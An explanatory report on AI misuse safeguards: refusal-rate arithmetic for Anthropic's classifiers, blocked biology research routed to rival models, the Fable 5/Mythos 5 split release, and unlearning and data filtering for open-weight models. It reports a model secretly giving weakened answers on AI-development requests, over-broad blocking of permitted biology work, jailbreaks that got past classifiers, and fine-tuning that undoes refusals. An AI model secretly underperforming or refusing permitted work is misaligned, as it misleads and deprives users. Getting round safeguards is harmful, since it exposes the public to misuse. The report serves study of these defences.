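The new safeguard uses 3.5% of the computing power used by the researchers' own version of the earlier pair of classifiers. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run the model for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system on a different model.

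In the table, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate designs refused even less. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate of an unguarded model. That earlier figure came from a small sample and classifiers for chemical weapons only, so the table's comparison is closer to like for like.

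The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious weaknesses on average. The chance of finding one or none would have been roughly one in nine, so luck could explain part of the difference.

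Bounty hunters aren't the strongest possible attackers either. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. These results are Anthropic's own, but the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

### One refusal in 2,000 requests

The system refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 in every million. The probe sends about 55,000 of every million requests to the stronger classifier, so that classifier clears about 99% of the requests it checks.

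Anthropic calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues measured the share of all queries that the system refused, so some of the 500 may be real attempts to get help with weapons. The number depends on how common such attempts are, which Anthropic doesn't report. The table shows three made-up possibilities, assuming that the system catches 95% of malicious requests, about the rate that the 2025 version achieved against automated attacks.

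| Malicious requests per million | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmless share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 499 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 490 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 81% |

If malicious requests are rare, almost everyone the system refuses is innocent, even though it refuses only one request in 2,000. With ten malicious requests per million, a more accurate classifier that wrongly refused half as many harmless requests would still be wrong in about 96% of its refusals. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a user is dangerous, and a company that banned people after one refusal would mostly ban innocent users.

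The average also doesn't show how unevenly the refusals are distributed. Most people never ask Claude about pathogens or toxic chemicals, so the mistakes probably affect the scientists who do much more often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose that laboratory scientists made 5,000 of the million requests and received 400 of the 500 refusals. Then 8% of their requests would be refused, while the overall rate would still be 0.05%.

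### What the classifiers stopped, and where users went

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) is a rare account of such classifiers in real use. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research. Anthropic doesn't name the institutions or countries involved, or claim that the scientists intended harm.

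In May 2026 a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The researchers proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of fever and severe pain, in ways that would affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found that the classifier had blocked every exchange related to these requests.

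The investigation led to an intermediary platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent sensitive requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, using software that Claude had largely written. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit documents about it.

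The classifier kept these researchers from getting Claude's help with the science, but they could still get help from other AI models. The value of a block therefore depends on the best model the user can turn to next. Sometimes that model is much weaker. In a second case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design.

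That case supports using classifiers, though the estimate is Anthropic's own. The protection would shrink if the unguarded alternatives became more capable. Anthropic can withdraw its older models, but it can't control a competitor's safeguards or recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The classifiers did not block the work in the other three cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The other two cases involved computer-aided design of venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes. The classifiers worked as intended in those two cases, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic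 banned both accounts for breaking its regional rules.

Anthropic says tests showed that older models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It can't say the same of today's models, and has put wider restrictions on recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It describes most as "ordinary civilian science" and says some had notable dual-use potential, but doesn't say how many. A CNN report carried by Scripps News went further than Anthropic, describing all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity. The search shows that researchers at these institutions use Claude despite the regional ban.

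Anthropic concludes that a classifier for advanced biology can't both allow beneficial work and prevent harm, because it can't reliably detect a user's intent. The company wants to keep filters on the most dangerous material and offer the rest through trusted access. But the people in these cases were working scientists, and checking their credentials wouldn't reveal the purpose of their research. Anthropic would still have to decide which institutions and governments to trust. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects to this arrangement because he sees companies making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

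## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers covered whole subjects instead of just weapons questions. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights with some of those classifiers switched off, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend critical software.

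Two months earlier, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the launch the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, but it doesn't give the number.

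Anthropic was also worried about biology. Its *System Card* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it can give them help they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic still placed the model below its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models.

### What happens to a flagged request

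Fable 5 kept Anthropic's existing classifiers for weapons questions and added new ones in four areas.

| Subject | Examples | What happened at launch | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Claude Opus 4.8 answered | Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities, but Opus still handles exploits |
| Biology and chemistry | Most questions in either subject | Opus 4.8 answered | Fable 5 answers many more health and study questions, and Opus 5 handles research |
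| Distillation | Collecting Claude's answers or reasoning to train another model | Opus 4.8 answered | Stronger protections in Fable 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Building leading AI models | Pretraining pipelines, large-scale training systems, AI chip design | Fable 5 answered with its ability secretly reduced | Opus answers and the user gets a notice |

Suppose someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A classifier flags the request and stops Fable 5 from answering. The app then sends the request to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the launch. The user sees a notice that the model has switched and an Opus label on the answer.

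Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, it may trigger another switch. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so a document that the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Software developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface get automatic switching only if they set it up.

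When the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. An attacker gets only what Opus would have given anyway, so Fable 5 adds no danger in that exchange, and an innocent user still gets an answer from a capable model instead of a refusal. This works only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer. On cyber tests, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus was producing the answers.

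Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The weapons safeguard the company tested the previous winter refused 0.05% of requests. A session can contain many requests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Fable 5's classifiers probably intervene far more often.

In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, though nobody was trying to evade them. In a separate bounty programme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. This is the most worrying of the three results, because a determined attacker would have more time.

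### The cost to biologists

Anthropic no longer believed that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. It feared that well-resourced groups could pass off dangerous work as ordinary research, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

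The company's example of dual-use work is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

Opus could still answer biologists' questions, so they lost only the difference in ability between the two models. Anthropic's launch post gives some idea of that difference. In blinded comparisons, the company's scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. The same post announced the biology restrictions, which kept most outside scientists from using the abilities it described. The rerouting drew a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

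For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's list of allowed and forbidden content and retrained the classifier. Biology-related switches to Opus fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and clinicians could get more help. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same 85% as a fall in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

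A blocked researcher could also pay twice. As of September, Anthropic charged for biology requests that Fable blocked before writing anything, and charged separately for the answer from Opus. The company says it bills for these refusals in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false alarms are rarer in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Blocks that also protect Anthropic

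The cyber and biology classifiers protect people outside the company, but they make Anthropic's model somewhat less useful. In the other two areas, Anthropic's commercial interests are harder to separate from safety.

Blocking distillation protects the public from unguarded copies of Claude, and Anthropic from competitors who would otherwise get the results of its research cheaply. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its latest techniques cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

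The block on building leading AI models caused more trouble. At launch, Fable 5 was set up to give weaker answers to requests for help with this work, without the user's knowledge. An engineer could have mistaken a weakened answer for the model's best attempt and built on it. Dean W. Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". *Behold Mythos!*, an article in The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the methods used to weaken the answers, including altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activations.

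Anthropic quickly dropped the secret version. By 11 June, its system card described a visible switch to Opus, as with cyber and biology requests.

Anthropic says it added the block because Claude could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a section heading in the system card refers to the first version as "our competitive use safeguards". The Batch objects even to the visible version and compares it to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival software on Windows. Anthropic's argument depends on the difference between developers with weak safeguards and those with good ones, but nothing in its description suggests that the block exempts competitors with good safeguards. Anthropic created access programmes for cyber defenders and life scientists, but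 neither was designed for people building AI models.

### Nineteen days off the market

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another DeepLearning.AI article, attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality at login, so it cut off every customer.

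Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic, assessing its own product, argues that this was a minor breach. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also identify the vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the Amazon researchers got an answer that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold, but it didn't give them any ability that attackers lacked. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

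Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. It deliberately has them block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the barrier should reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. Fable 5 had a wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic says the Amazon result fell within it. With a wide margin, outsiders can find the model giving an answer it was meant to block, but they can't easily tell from the answer alone whether the breach matters.

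On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to resume using Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension began. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn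 it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right.

### Fewer blocks, more levels of access

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again as one model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that the launch could be a new approach to releases, in which developers must address customers' complaints as well as offer a more intelligent model. Anthropic cut prices, offered businesses more privacy and reduced how often the safeguards block requests.

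Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Anthropic achieved some of this reduction by changing its rules to let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling attackers from defenders.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, it blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If this cyber reduction and the earlier one of about 60% apply to similar use, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did before September (0.4 × 0.4). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

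Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the gap between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce usefulness. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks. These losses are small for a general user, but a virologist or someone who tests networks by attacking them would lose more, because the classifiers block much of their work.

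Anthropic serves such users through trusted access. In June it said some biomedical researchers would be able to join a programme within weeks. By 1 September it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members can use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while the cyber safeguards stay in place. As of 1 September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

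Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for security work, had three tiers of access by October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access, and Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access in depth. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and meet security requirements. Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to share its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. John Thickstun's objection to companies making such judgements without democratic oversight applies here too, although the US government now takes part in some of them.

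### Similar limits at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also limited who could use a model's full cyber abilities. On 1 September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber risk (*Path to Astra*), and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards for more users through its Daybreak programme. By the time Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber, which can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

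Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Restricting access to a whole model gives attackers fewer chances than restricting certain subjects, but it also keeps most customers from using the model for harmless work. Developers may also limit access because they lack computing capacity. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans two weeks after launch and charge for it separately until it had enough.

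### Built in full, then rationed

Fable 5's weights contain all of Mythos 5's cybersecurity and biology capabilities. Anthropic built these capabilities first and then decided who could use them. The company has to keep extending its safeguards to other models, because an ability it reserved for vetted users at the start of September was in Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for everyday work, by October. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off beats Mythos 5.1 on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test.

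AI research is an exception. While training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas. This limit comes closer to removing a capability than anything else in the Fable releases. It affects the field in which Anthropic's competitors work, but it can't simply be a way for Anthropic to keep the best tool for itself, because it also applies to vetted customers and to Anthropic's own researchers if they use the same model.

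There is a good case that the split release was a responsible way to stage access. Defenders got Mythos Preview two months before the public got Fable 5, so they had time to repair software. *Behold Mythos!* considers the split reasonable for that reason. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that users who resent being switched to Opus are making the wrong comparison, because without the classifiers they wouldn't have had Mythos at all and would have used Opus all the time instead of in 5% of sessions.

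One can also see the releases as selective sale, with Anthropic selling what it can as soon as it can and deciding who may buy the rest. It accepted that Fable 5 would serve biologists poorly so that it could release the model quickly. Some observers also suspect that the warnings about Mythos are advertising. *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Meta, told an event that Mythos was the best public model for finding bugs but not an unprecedented one. At the same event, Mike Krieger of Anthropic insisted that the warnings were not marketing. Outsiders have little evidence about the biological risks. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, another LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks.

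Anthropic's prices count against the commercial explanation, because Mythos costs the same per token as Fable and vetted customers pay no premium for looser safeguards. Anthropic's treatment of security products fits that explanation better. In October 2026 it wasn't yet accepting applications from companies that wanted to sell vulnerability scanners built on the models in its cyber programme, but its own scanner, Claude Security, already ran on Mythos 5.1. Business customers could later use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the programme. The restriction had a safety advantage, since Anthropic can monitor its own scanner more closely than another company's, but it also left Anthropic with less competition.

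## Removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models

Anthropic can sell one model with two sets of safeguards because it keeps control of the weights. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the classifiers and cheaply undo the trained refusals. The developer can't ban that person, fix their copy after someone discovers a new jailbreak, or take the copy back.

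The remaining option is to remove the knowledge itself. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can give little help with that task, even if it doesn't refuse. Researchers have tried both unlearning and data filtering, and some developers now filter the training data of models they release.

### How far open models lag behind

Removal also matters to companies that keep their weights private, because open models soon catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At the start of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Unless open developers take their own precautions, a closed company that withholds an ability may keep it from attackers for only about four to seven months.

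On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had overtaken Claude Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for one kind of programming. The British institute and its US counterpart then tested K3's hacking skills. One test measured how far a model could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The other simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

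| Model | Average score on the browser flaws | Flaws exploited to gain full control | Average steps completed in the network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US closed models, safeguards off | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |

The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers can't do that. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits and attacks. An attacker without trusted access may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than the US models, even though it is weaker. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulation had no defenders.

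The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so well on popular benchmarks but so much worse at hacking. Nobody has shown this, but if it is right, refusals by closed companies' models may have also held back an open competitor, because Kimi K3 couldn't learn from answers those models never gave.

### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

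*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a common way to measure how well dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model. Earlier tests of hazardous knowledge were private and narrow, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), so most researchers could not use them to compare methods. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which about 1,270 cover biology, 1,990 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry (the part Bowen and colleagues used). The questions test knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless to publish. One biology question, for example, asks which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

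Li and colleagues also proposed RMU, an unlearning method that lowered a model's WMDP score while largely preserving its general ability. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), researchers still usually judge unlearning by comparing a model's accuracy on WMDP with its accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25% on WMDP by guessing, and its MMLU score should not change.

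A low WMDP score turned out to be weak evidence that a model had lost the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reviewed the research and found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo existing removal techniques. They quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over an ability, so further training on a related task can quickly restore it.

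*Deep Ignorance* found the same weakness in circuit breaking, a newer method that trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal activity. Circuit breaking worked well against questions and hostile prompts, but its protection quickly disappeared after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company could therefore restore dangerous knowledge by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

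### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most thorough public test of leaving dangerous text out of a model's training data. It compares several models trained from scratch with and without text related to biological threats.

The researchers had a large language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology for the filter's word search. About 92% of the training documents passed this search. The rest could go to the classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 examples to tell threat-related text from ordinary biology. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 chips, under 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

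Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more specialised material. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the specialised data. A milder filter used the classifier on the specialised data and removed 5.0% of it. The researchers replaced the documents removed by both filters so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

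The researchers also had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% on WMDP's biology questions just by choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and created a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, although circuit breaking lowered scores further.

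The filtered models lost no measurable ability outside biology on tests of exam questions, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the post-training methods. Training on the Wikipedia articles that had disabled circuit breaking had no effect on the filtered models.

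O'Brien and colleagues also tried planting false information about biological threats in the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and often left the model with more knowledge of those threats than filtering did. They suspect that the model still learned enough from the false documents to guess well on multiple-choice questions.

These models are small, handle only text and have no training as chat assistants, so it's uncertain whether the results would hold for a leading model. Rathi and Radford found some evidence that size helps, since filtering out medical knowledge became more effective as their models grew. In the largest, it set back learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. They got the best results by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because the model lost less harmless knowledge that way.

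Developers may be able to do more than filter the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model normally on filtered data, but periodically trained it to get worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

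### Anthropic's smaller effect

In August 2025 Anthropic published its own filtering experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of finding harmful documents and chose a small classifier similar to those used to safeguard Claude. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

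Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would score 25% and the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above that level. Tests of general knowledge, programming and prose showed no significant drop. But the model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and it kept two-thirds of it. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, trained its unfiltered model until it scored above 50% and deliberately filtered out more than necessary.

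Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on test documents and still filter training data poorly. A classifier based on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on sample documents that Anthropic had generated. But when the researchers added it to their filter as a second check, the filtered model's score on harmful questions rose slightly above the unfiltered model's. They think real training documents differed too much from the samples. They didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge. That risk matters most for open-weight models, but Anthropic would also face it if someone stole a model.

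It's hard to know how widely companies filter the training data for their commercial models. *Deep Ignorance* lists several developers that mention filtering, but none of them explains what it removed or how well this worked. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that experiments of this kind are too expensive for most academic and non-profit groups, but that large companies could easily afford them: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She attributed their secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

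### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. It had reused its GPT-4o filters to remove some hazardous material from the training data, and had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It had also trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers could undo this refusal training, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous they could make the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters.

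Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train an open-weight model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

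One biology test covers the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, but the retrained model scored above the roughly 20% that the researchers estimated for human experts. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that skill.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with web access. It improved little at hacking, and without hints it failed every exercise that simulated an attack on a network.

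OpenAI concluded from this comparison that gpt-oss might go slightly beyond the biological abilities of existing open models but that the added risk was small, and it published the weights. The comparison may have overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI hadn't retrained the rival models, and an attacker could have made those more capable too.

However, Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in comparing each new model with those already available. Each release could add very little risk, but a series of them could still reach a dangerous level. They recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk, and expect that even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues.

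The filtering had little visible effect. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on about twice as much biology text, and found that they did equally well in biology. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which removed the relevant documents entirely. A model may still learn a fact when half the documents containing it remain. OpenAI took the result as a hopeful sign that an attacker might gain little by training the model on more biology text. It didn't test this by training the model on the documents it had filtered out, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

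METR reviewed the plans for the tests and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could suggest only changes that would take no more than 14 working days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights (METR, 2025). It asked for clear criteria for placing a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, but they can't check how close either model came to those thresholds.

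The tests still set a useful standard because they addressed what an attacker could do after release. By comparison, the evidence for filtering is limited, since the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two chips, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot disclosed

Four months after gpt-oss, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model that it described as only slightly behind the best American ones. Its system card didn't mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that skipping such tests would be "extremely irresponsible", but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run them without publishing the results. Transformer also thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

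DeepSeek disclosed more in 2026, when it paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to assess the August version of its V4 Pro model and agreed not to change or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model could help people discover and exploit software flaws, though it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model beat human experts or other human baselines on some biology tests and might help with tasks such as solving laboratory problems. In all five risk areas, its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the strongest open and closed models.

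Concordia AI also tested the safeguards and found that the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Extra guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, with the biggest improvement in biology, but people who run their own copy can leave the guardrails off. *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026), from the Portuguese news site dnoticias.pt, similarly reports the researchers' warning that malicious users with enough technical skill could get around the improvements.

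The assessment is a clear improvement on the silence about V3.2, but Concordia AI published it on 26 November, about three months after the model came out and too late to influence the release. The testers also used the model only through DeepSeek's online interface and did not retrain it. They measured what V4 Pro does with and without guardrails, but not how dangerous an attacker could make it by retraining it, which OpenAI had measured for gpt-oss.

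According to DeepSeek's model card for V4, the company protects privacy by excluding sensitive personal information, credit card numbers and unique identification details from its training sources. This protects people in a way that refusals can't once the weights are public, because nobody can extract a card number that wasn't in the training data.

Other Chinese developers have turned to outside evaluators. Tencent had two firms review its Hy4 model, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, worked with Concordia AI in September, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without funding or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Those tests mainly measured whether the model obeys instructions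 and accepts being shut down, rather than what it knows about weapons.

Moonshot went further than testing and tried to remove a model's hacking ability. In October 2026, about three months after Kimi K3, it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. During development, the company had found that material on hacking and software vulnerabilities had ended up in two later stages of training, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot removed it from both stages and kept the general programming material.

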